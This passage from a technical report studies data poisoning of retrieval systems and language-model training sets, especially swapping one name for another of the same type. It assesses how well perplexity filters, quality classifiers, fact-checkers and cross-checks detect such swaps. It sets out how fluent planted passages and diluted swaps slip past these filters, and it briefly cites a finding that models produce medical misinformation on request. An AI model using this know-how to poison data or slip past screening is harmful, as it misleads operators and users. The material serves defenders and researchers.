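A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and the score on a second corpus was 59.4%. A one-to-one comparison on the first corpus would have given 77.6% or more. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters scored below 50% on that corpus. Small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in training, which lowers the score, so a result below 50% doesn't mean they preferred errors.

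Against one consistent false rule, none of the four model sizes favoured the truth. Their scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, or from 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored about 50% against a consistent rule and 54% to 57% against random errors. The one exception was a differently built rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. Models favoured the truth over that rule, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why.

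The number of copies mattered more. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

Another experiment used same-type substitution on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other used a single mapping, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models with up to 86 million parameters were trained on equal amounts of true and altered text. With the single mapping, they preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth.

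When the replacement names were random, the models preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs, but Krestnikov warns against drawing conclusions from this. A typical paragraph contained eight replaced names, each with many possible substitutes, so a model that only copied frequencies would prefer the true paragraph almost every time. He also makes no claims about production models, which are far larger.

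Whether swaps are random or consistent could still matter in practice, even for a model that only copies frequencies. In the 20-page example, if the ten false pages each give a different name, Velin remains the most likely answer by a wide margin. If all ten name Korr, the two names are tied, and altering one more page puts Korr ahead. Krestnikov's models showed a similar pattern when they had to write out solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, while those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%.

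For larger models, Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. Their main experiments trained models to produce unwanted output when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted that behavior. A false fact about a well-known bridge is contradicted by every accurate page about it, so the number of altered documents needed probably depends on how many accurate ones remain. Counting the documents that support each important fact is therefore useful for a training set too. One false version repeated across many documents is more worrying than the same number of unrelated errors.

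## Screening by fluency

If altered pages can change a model's answers, an operator will want to catch them before they enter the index or the training set. One check that takes relatively little compute is to score how natural each text looks with a language model and remove the texts that score badly. This can catch garbled text well, but a page with one swapped name is much harder to catch because all but a word or two of it is genuine.

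### Perplexity, AUC and false alarms

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens w_1, …, w_N, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ).

Each term −log p is the surprise at one token, measured in nats. A token that is one nat more surprising is about 2.7 times less likely. A perplexity of 30 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 30 equally likely tokens.

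Many tests of perplexity report an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. But an operator has to set a threshold, so the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more useful. To measure it, a tester picks the threshold that flags, say, 1% of clean texts and calculates the share of altered texts above it.

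The two measures can give very different impressions. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, scored PoisonedRAG's published passages with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still often use for this purpose. The AUC was 0.773, but with the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages, the filter caught none of the planted ones. The planted passages tended to be more surprising to the model than clean ones, but none was as surprising as the most surprising 1% of clean passages.

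Kumar and Sahaym also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a filter that flags everything catches every attack.

### Why one name hardly changes the score

Perplexity averages over the whole text, which dilutes the effect of a swap. Suppose a swap changes two tokens in a 200-token passage, and each new token is 6 nats more surprising than the old one, or about 400 times less likely. Total surprisal rises by 12 nats and the average by 12/200 = 0.06, which multiplies perplexity by exp(0.06), an increase of about 6%.

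Perplexity varies far more than that among clean passages. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), which presents an attack that plants fluent passages, reports GPT-2 perplexity for clean passages from Natural Questions. The mean was 28.4, with a standard deviation of 12.7 and a 95th percentile of 48.6. The swap would raise an average passage from 28.4 to about 30.2. Pushing it past the 95th percentile would take about 18 tokens as surprising as those two. If every altered passage rose by 6%, the AUC would be only about 0.54.

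Shorter windows reduce the dilution. In a window of 20 tokens, the same 12 nats raise the average by 0.6 and the perplexity by about 82%, from 28.4 to nearly 52. But perplexity varies much more across short windows of clean text, because they contain less ordinary wording to offset one unusual word. A rare surname, a chemical name or a foreign address can raise perplexity just as much.

"Marta Velin" is itself a rare name. If it never appeared in a model's training data, the model will assign the true designer of the Orlen Bridge about the same probability as the false one, so the extra 6 nats may not exist.

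Short windows also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. A 200-token passage contains ten 20-token windows. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of clean passages would contain at least one flagged window. To keep the rate at 5% per passage, the operator would have to set a higher threshold that flags only about one clean window in 200, and the filter would then miss more swaps.

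Language models assign higher probability to names that have already appeared in a text, so if an attacker replaces every mention of a name on a page, most of the added surprisal will come at the first mention. Replacing only some mentions is easier to detect by fluency, because "Ines Korr" then appears where the earlier text makes "Marta Velin" more likely.

Kumar and Sahaym demonstrated dilution with planted text. In a medical corpus, a GPT-2 threshold caught about 94% of the passages they had generated from PoisonedRAG's template, but detection collapsed when they padded the passages with ordinary prose. Padding with shuffled words did not help the attacker, because shuffled words are themselves surprising. A page with one swapped name already has the protection of padding, since the rest of it is ordinary prose.

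### The perplexity test in LogicPoison

Xiao and colleagues tested whether perplexity can reveal swapped names by comparing 500 random clean texts with 500 random texts altered by LogicPoison. The AUC was 0.57. They conclude that the two groups are almost indistinguishable, and attribute this to replacing each name with another of the same type.

With 500 texts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.57 is roughly 0.53 to 0.61, so the altered texts were probably slightly more surprising, but the difference is of little practical use. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that flags 5% of clean texts would catch about 8% of altered ones. In a collection of 100,000 passages with 100 altered, it would catch about eight of the altered passages and wrongly flag about 5,000 clean ones.

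A more serious problem is that it's unclear how Xiao and colleagues computed perplexity. They say they used "OpenAI's tiktoken cl100k_base model", following the PoisonedRAG paper. But cl100k_base is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it can't produce a perplexity by itself. They may have combined it with a language model, but they don't name one. The result agrees with the dilution arithmetic, but it's weak evidence because it can't be reproduced as described.

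A sound replication would report the scoring model and its version, the length of each passage, and the number of tokens changed. It would score the same passages before and after the swap, set the threshold using a separate set of clean documents, and report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Replacing some names with true aliases would again be a useful control.

LogicPoison's question sets draw on Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data. A model trained on the original page can easily predict the true name, so a swapped name stands out more than it would in a company's private records. A repeat of the test should therefore include text that cannot have been in the scoring model's training data.

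### Results on planted text

Perplexity filters have been better at detecting planted text, though their success depends heavily on how the attacker wrote it. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* reports that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9 on earlier attacks. Many of those attacks change individual tokens to raise a passage's search rank, which leaves strings no person would write.

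Newer attacks avoid high perplexity. Qian's passages averaged 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean text, because the attack rejects any candidate that scores above 50. Passages from Joint-GCG, an older attack that tunes tokens, averaged 156.3. A separate filter with its threshold at 50 caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's passages but only 8.7% of Qian's. The same threshold would flag just under 5% of clean passages, so the filter did little better than chance on Qian's.

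Results for PoisonedRAG differ sharply. In Qian's tests, its passages had an average perplexity of 412.6, high enough for any filter to catch, but Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 filter in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* missed every PoisonedRAG passage. Kumar and Sahaym used the passages that PoisonedRAG's creators released, whereas Qian rebuilt the attack. Qian probably used the variant for attackers with access to the retriever, and that variant garbles the text by tuning tokens. Anyone quoting a detection rate for PoisonedRAG needs to say which variant was tested.

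Planted text can even be more fluent than the genuine text around it. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that lead a system to give vague answers instead of wrong ones, a result they call a soft failure. They scored the documents with Llama-2-7B and got very different results on three question sets:

| Text tested | Scoring model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
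| LogicPoison's name swaps | Unclear | 0.57 |
| PoisonedRAG's passages, Natural Questions | GPT-2 | 0.773 |
| Passages from PoisonedRAG's template, medical corpus | GPT-2 | 0.993 |
| Soft-failure documents, Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 0.548 |
| Soft-failure documents, HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.760 |
| Soft-failure documents, FiQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.197 |

On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, the AUC of 0.197 means that the planted document was less surprising than the genuine one in about 80% of pairs. This is probably because a language model wrote the planted documents, and such text tends to be easy for models to predict. An operator could reverse the rule for FiQA and flag unusually fluent text, but the reversed rule would do worse than chance on HotpotQA. Neither rule is well suited to detecting name swaps, because the altered page keeps its original author's style.

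### Comparing the two halves of a text

A planted passage often joins two kinds of writing, such as a string designed for the search engine and a plain false statement. RAGuard, a filter from Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, looks for the join. It splits each retrieved text into two parts and calculates the average surprise per token in each. If f is that average, the two scores are

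PD = f(first part) − f(second part)

PM = max( f(first part), f(second part) ).

To set the thresholds, RAGuard scores 1,000 random texts from the collection. It then flags any text whose PD falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or whose PM falls in the top 2.5%. A third test flags texts that are unusually similar to the question. These are the results against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions:

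| Filter | Planted texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 40.7% | 69.7% |
| Perplexity in windows | 29.2% | 20.4% |
| PD and PM only | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| PD, PM and similarity | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The last two rows can't come from the same run, because adding a test can only increase the number of clean texts flagged. The gap is small and may come from random variation. PD and PM alone missed more planted texts on the other two main question sets (35.0% on MS MARCO and 29.5% on HotpotQA).

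Much of RAGuard's success seems to depend on the question that opens each PoisonedRAG passage. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard and tested it on the released passages with and without that question. RAGuard missed 19.1% of the planted passages with the question and 76.3% without it, and 93% of the shortened passages still reached the search results.

Cheng and colleagues did not test name swaps, but the dilution arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect. Two altered tokens in one half of a 200-token passage raise that half's average surprise by 12/100 = 0.12 nats, or its perplexity by about 13%. That increase is small compared with the variation among Qian's clean passages, where the standard deviation was about 45% of the mean, and halves should vary at least as much as whole passages. If the attacker replaced mentions in both halves, the two increases would partly cancel in PD. The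 similarity test wouldn't help either, because the altered page resembles the question about as much as the original did.

### Measuring surprise only at names

A filter could avoid dilution entirely by scoring only the names. For each name, it would calculate the surprise given the text before it, then flag the page if any name scored too high. Rare names would score high everywhere, so the filter would also need to subtract the surprise of the same name in a neutral sentence:

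excess surprise = −log p(name | page so far) + log p(name | neutral sentence).

A high value means the name is less expected on this page than elsewhere. The score should catch crude swaps, such as a fashion designer credited with a famous bridge. It can't help with the Orlen Bridge, because a model that has learned nothing about either designer has no basis for ranking one name above the other. On well-known subjects, the score mostly reflects which facts the model has learned, so it is a weak form of fact-checking.

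An attacker can also choose names that the model is likely to predict. *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2022) creates difficult test articles this way. GPT-2 is given a news article up to the first mention of a name and continues the text. If the continuation begins with a different name of the same type, that name replaces the original throughout the article. In a list of a start-up's investors, GPT-2 generated "Samsung" in place of "Relay Ventures", a less famous firm. The false name may well be less surprising than the true one here, and a filter based on surprise would then favour the altered page.

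Jawahar and colleagues didn't measure surprise at names. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify whole articles as genuine or altered, which directly tests how much the text alone gives away. Half of the 8,000 test articles were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was:

| Replacement names | One name replaced | Up to three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from rare names | 67.1% | 84.3% |
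| Drawn from frequent names | 65.6% | 83.9% |
| Chosen by GPT-2 | 67.1% | 78.8% |

The classifier clearly picked up a signal that perplexity misses, but the signal was too weak to rely on. It caught about half of the articles with one rare replacement name, and its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about one genuine article in seven. Using GPT-2 to choose the names made little difference for articles with one swap, but made articles with several swaps harder to detect.

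These figures are probably optimistic for a defender using a similar classifier, because the training set contained thousands of articles altered by the same method as the test articles. A defender is unlikely to have such examples from a real attacker. A newer model would probably do better on famous subjects because it knows more facts about them, but it still would not know the facts in private records.

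Finding the altered name was even harder than flagging the article. Jawahar and colleagues trained another version of RoBERTa to mark the altered tokens, and it marked none. Almost every token in the training data was genuine, so it learned to label every token as genuine. A reviewer given an article flagged by such a system would have to check every name in it.

### Learned quality scores

Some systems use a model trained to judge quality instead of one that predicts the next token. Machine translation has the most developed scores of this kind. They usually compare a translation with a reference, a translation of the same text made or corrected by a person. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested whether these scores detect errors in the reference.

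In one test, Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with others of the same type and left the translations unchanged. A metric's score should then fall, because the correct translation now disagrees with the reference. With the fewest names replaced, the score rose instead in 38% of segments for xCOMET-XXL and 30% for MetricX-24-XXL, two of the strongest metrics. Replacing more names reduced this to 9% and 12%. Kim and colleagues also tried to detect altered references from the gap between a score that uses the reference and one that ignores it. For swapped names, the AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

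Another result in the paper casts doubt on this apparently strong evidence that learned scores overlook names. chrF, a simpler score from 0 to 100, measures how many character sequences the translation and reference share. It rose by 43 points on average after the names in the reference changed. Replacing a correct name should make the reference less like the translation, so such a large rise suggests that the altered references differed from the clean ones in much more than names. They may have been based on text closer to the translations being scored. If so, the figures for the learned scores are unreliable too.

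The test also differs from fluency screening because the swap is in the reference and the stronger systems can compare names across texts, while a fluency filter has only the altered page. *REBEAL* therefore gives a reason to test a quality score on swapped names before trusting it, but not a detection rate for ordinary documents.

### Filters for training data

Builders of training sets use quality scores to select from billions of web pages, and poisoned text can score well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to web crawlers that collect training data. They checked 158 of its text documents by hand. About 70% contained at least one error, and 42% stated a false fact. One sports report mentions the "Fort Worth Astros". The Astros are from Houston, so this resembles a same-type substitution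 of one Texas city for another.

The learned classifier used to filter DCLM-baseline, a public training set, rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered web crawl. The poisoned text also had a median perplexity of 31, lower than the 42 for FineWeb, a set of web pages that had already passed quality filters. A filter that scored predictable text higher would therefore rank the poisoned text above FineWeb.

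The classifier was probably responding to style rather than to false statements, since most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation and an unfiltered crawl contains a lot of poor writing. Three older poisoning attacks allow a better comparison because clean versions of the same documents exist. The share of documents that survived filters and full selection pipelines differed by at most 6.4 percentage points between the poisoned and clean versions.

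The full DCLM pipeline is also much stricter than the classifier alone. It kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text, but also only 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept 13.0% and 50.8% of the poisoned text. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, and none of the pipelines removed text because it was wrong.

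A swapped name should have even less effect on these filters than Poison Fountain's text did. Replacing Velin with Korr doesn't change the page's length, layout, punctuation or style, so a page that passed before the swap will almost certainly pass after it. Quality filters also favour well-written reference pages, where a false name is more likely to mislead people.

### What a fluency screen is good for

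A perplexity filter is still worth running where outsiders can add text. It catches passages made by tuning individual tokens, as the 94.2% detection rate for Joint-GCG shows, and it should also find accidental damage such as scanning errors and failed text extraction. Against same-type substitution, it will at best find clumsy swaps, such as a town named as a bridge's designer or a Russian verb with the wrong ending, and only if it uses short windows.

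The operator should score each document when it enters the collection, since its perplexity doesn't depend on the user's question. Scoring at question time adds a needless delay, which Kumar and Sahaym measured at an average of about half a second per question for a GPT-2 filter on a desktop processor. The operator should set thresholds using clean documents of the same kind, because a parts catalogue full of rare names will look abnormal if the threshold comes from news articles.

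An operator can test whether the filter catches swapped names by running it on a few hundred clean pages and a private copy of each with one name replaced, using a threshold set on other pages. If the filter flags altered copies about as often as originals, a low perplexity score should not count as evidence that the names on a page are correct. The surprisal of individual names may still help the operator decide which pages to check first.

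## Screening by fact-checking

Unlike a fluency filter, a fact-checker compares a page's claims with an outside record. Anyone with a reliable register of bridges can refute "The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr" in seconds. The hard part is finding such a register and checking a large collection against it without raising too many false alarms.

### From a page to a verdict

Automated fact-checkers usually split a text into claims, work out who or what each name refers to, look for evidence elsewhere, and judge whether the evidence supports each claim. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAITH, which does this for medical answers written by language models. The same steps would work for screening documents before they enter a collection.

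FAITH first uses GPT-4o to turn the text into triples. The altered bridge sentence would become (Orlen Bridge, designed by, Ines Korr). A sentence may contain several claims, so "Ines Korr, who was born in Pelm, designed the Orlen Bridge" yields one triple for the birthplace and another for the designer.

Next, FAITH matches each name to an entry in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a reference that links different terms for the same medical concept, so it can treat "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" as the same thing. Matching people is often harder because an engineer and a novelist may both be called Ines Korr. A wrong match can hide a swap or cause a false alarm.

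For evidence, FAITH finds the shortest path between the claim's two entities in UMLS, which holds 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. It then measures how closely the relations on that path, r_1 to r_n, resemble the claimed relation r:

S = (1/n) Σ cos(r_i, r),

where cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The final score also depends on how often the relations occur together and whether the path runs through very general concepts, which count as weaker evidence. A claim with a positive score agrees with the graph, and one with a negative score conflicts with it.

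A path score can be too high for a claim with a swapped name. Suppose a graph records that Velin designed the Orlen Bridge, that Korr designed the Dova Bridge, and that both bridges cross the river Sael. A path leads from the Orlen Bridge through the river and the Dova Bridge to Korr, which may lend some support to the false claim that Korr designed the Orlen Bridge. A better test is to look up the Orlen Bridge's designer in the graph and compare that name with the one in the claim.

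This lookup is decisive only when a relation has a single correct value. A person has one birthplace, so a different town in a reliable record refutes the claim. But a bridge can have two designers, so a record that names only Velin doesn't rule out Korr. Dates, birthplaces and serial numbers are therefore easier to check than collaborators or awards.

FAITH also averages its claim scores into one score for the whole text. A single false name among 20 claims would barely change that average, so an operator looking for swaps should use the individual scores.

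### Names are easier to refute than framing

A swapped name creates a specific false claim that a fact-checker can check, but a page can also mislead using only true claims. An article on the Orlen Bridge could accurately report that the city rejected Velin's first design and that two other bridges collapsed in the year the Orlen Bridge opened. Every claim would pass a fact-check, but readers might conclude that the bridge is unsafe.

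In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well misleading articles withstand fact-checking. They used seven models and seven prompting methods to produce 5,880 articles, half invented from a topic and half misleading rewrites of genuine articles. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web for evidence.

The agent found support for 10% to 53% of claims in the invented articles and 25% to 83% in the rewrites, depending on the method. The published differences imply that it found support for about 96% of claims in the genuine articles. A rewrite can therefore mislead readers even when four out of five of its claims are supported. For one method, Huang and colleagues concluded that detecting the manipulation required comparing the rewrite directly with the original article.

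These rewrites changed far more than names, so the percentages don't measure same-type substitution. A page with one swapped name would probably keep almost all of its support, and only a claim-by-claim report would reveal the swap.

### Checks that never consult an outside record

Some systems described as factual verification compare only material that the system already holds. The detector that Giri and colleagues tested on name swaps is part of an "evaluation agent", which gives each answer a trust score:

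T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F is how strongly the retrieved documents support the answer, C is how consistent the documents are with each other, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. The score falls further if P is above 0.70. The agent calculates F with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another.

If the altered page credits Korr and the model answers "Ines Korr", the page fully supports the answer, so F is high. F therefore measures whether the answer is faithful to the documents, not whether they are true. In a test that mixed four kinds of tampering, F alone detected none of the poisoned samples.

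Accuracy figures can make such a system look better than it is. Giri and colleagues' main tests each had about 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones, so a baseline that trusted everything would be right 85% of the time. The agent also scored 85% on name swaps while catching none of them. In repeat runs, it caught one swap out of 30. On FEVER, a standard set of claims for testing fact-checkers, the agent's accuracy on mixed tampering was 73%, well below the baseline.

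Factuality scores were also inconclusive for about 70% of bare FEVER claims of 8 to 12 words. The altered bridge sentence has eight words, so splitting a page into claims that short may leave too little context to judge them. Giri and colleagues lengthened the texts by adding a question and the verdict on the claim. An operator won't have that verdict, but can restore the page title and neighbouring sentences.

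The agent did catch some swaps in a second collection of 40 rules for writing secure software. It flagged seven of the 12 samples whose source rule had an altered identifier or value, but none of the 12 whose source rule had been weakened with misleading qualifiers. This fits the idea that specific details are easier to check than framing, though each group had only 12 samples.

It also flagged 17 of the 68 samples labelled clean, so its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 85% for accepting every sample as clean. Some of those 17 flags may have been correct, because Giri and colleagues labelled each sample by its own source document, and a question labelled clean could still have retrieved another rule that contained a swap. They conclude that detecting swaps requires outside knowledge and suggest Wikidata, but they haven't tested it.

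Filters that judge plausibility have a similar weakness. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AURA, a way for the owner of a knowledge graph to spoil it for thieves. AURA adds plausible false entries that only someone with a secret key can identify. To make one kind of entry, AURA copies a genuine link and replaces the entity at one end with a wrong one that a link-prediction model ranks highly. This is much like a same-type substitution, except that the true entry stays in the graph. To make the other kind, AURA invents an entity and copies a real entity's links to it.

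Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false entries to a graph called MetaQA and tried several ways of finding them:

| Filter | False entries found or removed |
|---|---|
| Unusual graph structure | 4.1% |
| Inconsistent meaning | 3.3% |
| Structure and meaning combined (SEKA) | 5.5% |
| Plausibility model trained on the clean graph | 19.8% |

Even after the last filter, the system gave wrong answers to 82.3% of the questions it had answered correctly before the false entries were added, compared with 94.7% without the filter. When AURA used only the entries that resemble name swaps, the inconsistent-meaning filter found 28.7% of them, compared with 3.3%, but more than two-thirds remained in the graph.

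The plausibility model did poorly even though its training data contained the right answers. It had learned which kinds of link are likely, and any bridge designer is a plausible designer for a given bridge. Looking up every entry in the clean graph would have exposed all the additions. Wang and colleagues also measured only how many false entries the filters removed, not how many true ones, so removing even 19.8% of the false entries may have meant losing many true ones.

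### A model's memory as the reference

When no database is available, an operator can check claims against the facts a language model learned in training. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would help little against LogicPoison in specialist settings, but they report no test of this claim.

*GraphRAG under Fire* tests the idea on an attack that adds false relations. The test removed a restriction from the system's prompt so that the model could draw on its own knowledge, but this barely helped on any subject. The attack's success rate fell by 2.1 points on general questions, 2.2 on geography, 5.8 on medicine and 0.9 on cyber-security. Medicine and cyber-security, the two specialist subjects, had the largest and smallest drops, so the results don't show that specialist knowledge is the problem.

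The prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge but did not ask it to verify the documents, so this was a weak version of the defence. The false passages also contained dates from after the model's training ended, and removing those dates lowered the attack's success rate by about 18 points on average. Swapping a name adds no such date, so the model's knowledge may be somewhat more useful against this attack if it covers the subject.

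*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) tested a more deliberate check, which filters retrieved passages through three layers before the model answers. The first layer groups passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages that open with words very similar to the question. In the third, a model answers the question from memory, summarises what each passage says about it, and judges each passage separately. The model drops a passage only if the passage strongly contradicts the remembered answer and shows no sign of a legitimate update.

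Asking the model the question before showing it the passage is sensible. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models don't reliably resist requests to generate medical misinformation, even when they know enough to spot the error. Judging passages one at a time also prevents several copies of the same false claim from outweighing the genuine text.

On Natural Questions, the third layer alone did not lower PoisonedRAG's success rate, which was 67% without a defence and 68% with that layer. In a later test with reworded planted passages, adding the third layer to the other two cut the attack success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%.

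Munir and colleagues don't explain why the layer did nothing on its own. It took about three seconds per question in the first test and added 16 to 19 seconds in the later one, even though it had fewer passages to judge, so it may not have judged every passage the first time. Both tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old, and a current model would have memorized more of the answers.

The layer also removed some genuine passages. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 12% of the time with the first two layers and 31% with all three. Munir and colleagues say this is probably because the model rejected evidence too readily for questions that require several facts.

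TRIS was tested only on planted passages, and its design could miss a swapped name. By default, it runs its third layer, in which a model checks the passage, only when the first two layers disagree. A genuine page with one altered name would probably pass both, so the model might never check it.

The third layer also compares each passage with the answer to the user's whole question. If the model answers from memory that the Orlen Bridge's designer was born in Tarsk, the altered bridge page doesn't contradict that answer, because the page mentions no birthplace. To catch this swap, the checker would have to verify the designer's name separately.

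The check is also limited to what the model has learned. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) found that models from 2023 recalled facts about popular subjects far better than facts about obscure ones. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after GPT-3.5-turbo's training, the third layer abstained on all ten and wrongly removed none of the 50 genuine passages. Abstaining is the right behaviour, but it means this layer does not protect private or recent facts.

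### When the outside record is missing, copied or out of date

An outside database solves the memory problem only if it covers the claim. If FAITH can't match the names in a claim, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a cautious choice, and it does prevent guesses. But if an attacker replaces a well-known name with one missing from the database, the false claim isn't counted, and the page's score may even rise. An operator should therefore report unverifiable claims separately and look closely at any page where the number of them has suddenly increased.

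Companies often have records that outsiders lack. They can check a supplier's name in an internal report against the purchasing system, and a job title against the staff directory. Such a record is useful only if the person who can edit the report cannot also edit the record.

**Copied references.** A match with a database is weak evidence if the database's information came from the altered page. Suppose an attacker changes the designer's name on an encyclopedia page, and both the document collection and the fact-checker's database include a snapshot of that page. The false name will then match the database.

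Large references often draw on the same sources as the documents they would be used to check. *FactNet* (2026), for example, links statements in Wikidata to supporting text from Wikimedia sites in 316 languages. A reviewer can use these links to trace a statement to its evidence, but if that evidence is the page under suspicion, it isn't a second source. An engineering register compiled from construction records would be a better check on the Orlen Bridge than another website that copied the encyclopedia.

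**Legitimate updates.** A checker may also flag a correct update as tampering. If a company appoints a new finance director, its own page may change weeks before the database does. A checker that compares only the two names cannot distinguish this update from a swap.

TRIS deals with this by keeping passages that appear to report a genuine update, but an attacker can fake such a passage, as Chen and colleagues did in KEPo.

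The checker needs dates only for facts that can change. If a document names someone as holding a job, for example, the checker needs to know who held it on the document's date. If the database has no dates and conflicts with the document, a person should contact the company or find the official announcement.

### Cost and false alarms

In VEX-Bench, checking an article cost about 12 times as much as generating it, with averages of 17.86 and 1.45 US cents. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast. Huang and colleagues estimated the checking cost from the length of the agent's transcripts and a price of 2.5 cents per web search. Searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, or between four and five searches per article.

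At that price, checking 100,000 pages would cost about $18,000, which many organisations could afford for an important collection. Checking a billion pages of training data would cost about $180 million. Human review is even less practical at that scale, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of entire training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

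A cheaper checker would still face the problem of base rates. Suppose a collection contains one million claims, of which 1,000 have been altered, and the checker is right 95% of the time on both altered and genuine claims:

| | Altered | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

The checker catches 950 of the 1,000 altered claims, but it raises 50,900 alarms in total, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 1.9%. Reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take a person more than 4,200 hours.

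The general formula is

precision = dA / (dA + fG),

where A and G are the numbers of altered and genuine claims, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. The 5% figure isn't especially pessimistic either. The VEX-Bench agent found no support for about 4% of the claims in genuine articles, though some of these may simply have lacked evidence either way.

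The same arithmetic applies to checks against structured databases. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues poisoned training data with medical misinformation, then checked the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the check's precision at about 80%.

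The check's precision would be much lower in a collection where altered text is rare. If half the passages in the simulation were harmful, the check must have flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one harmful passage per 1,000, its precision would be about 0.4%. The check also examined what models wrote, so a flag would warn a user about an answer but would not show the operator which document caused it.

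An operator can reduce false alarms by checking only the claims on pages that untrusted people can overwrite. Suppose there are 20,000 such claims, including all 1,000 altered ones. Checking only these produces 950 true alarms and 950 false ones, which raises precision from 1.9% to 50%. This works only if the operator has identified those pages correctly.

A second check on the flagged claims can also help. If it were right 95% of the time and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 900 true alarms and 2,500 false ones, a precision of about 27%. Two checks that use the same database tend to make the same mistakes, so the second needs a different source.

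An operator can measure a fact-checker's detection and false-alarm rates with the same private-copy test used for a fluency filter. Unverifiable claims need a separate count, because a checker that returns no verdict on most claims may raise very few false alarms and still miss nearly every swap.

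## Comparing documents with each other and with earlier versions

Many private and obscure facts have no outside record to check against, but an operator can still compare the documents in a collection with one another. If two pages credit Marta Velin with the Orlen Bridge and a third credits Ines Korr, someone should find out why. The operator can also compare a page with an older copy of itself, which works even if no other page mentions the bridge.

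### Asking the question in other words

Weller and colleagues, who measured the damage from altered Wikipedia articles, also built a defence that relies on the same fact appearing on several pages. An attacker may change the birthplace on Barack Obama's page but overlook the page about his mother, which a differently worded question may retrieve.

The system first answers the question from 100 retrieved passages and counts how many of them contain its answer. If more than five do, it keeps the answer. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes about ten new questions that should have the same answer, and the system searches again with each one. It answers the original question from each new set of passages and takes a vote, ignoring any answer that five or fewer passages contain.

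These are the shares of questions that Fusion-in-Decoder still answered correctly, without and with the defence:

| Articles altered | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% / 63.9% | 87.0% / 90.8% |
| 10 | 9.3% / 18.5% | 49.4% / 62.8% |
| 100 | 2.6% / 9.1% | 13.8% / 33.2% |

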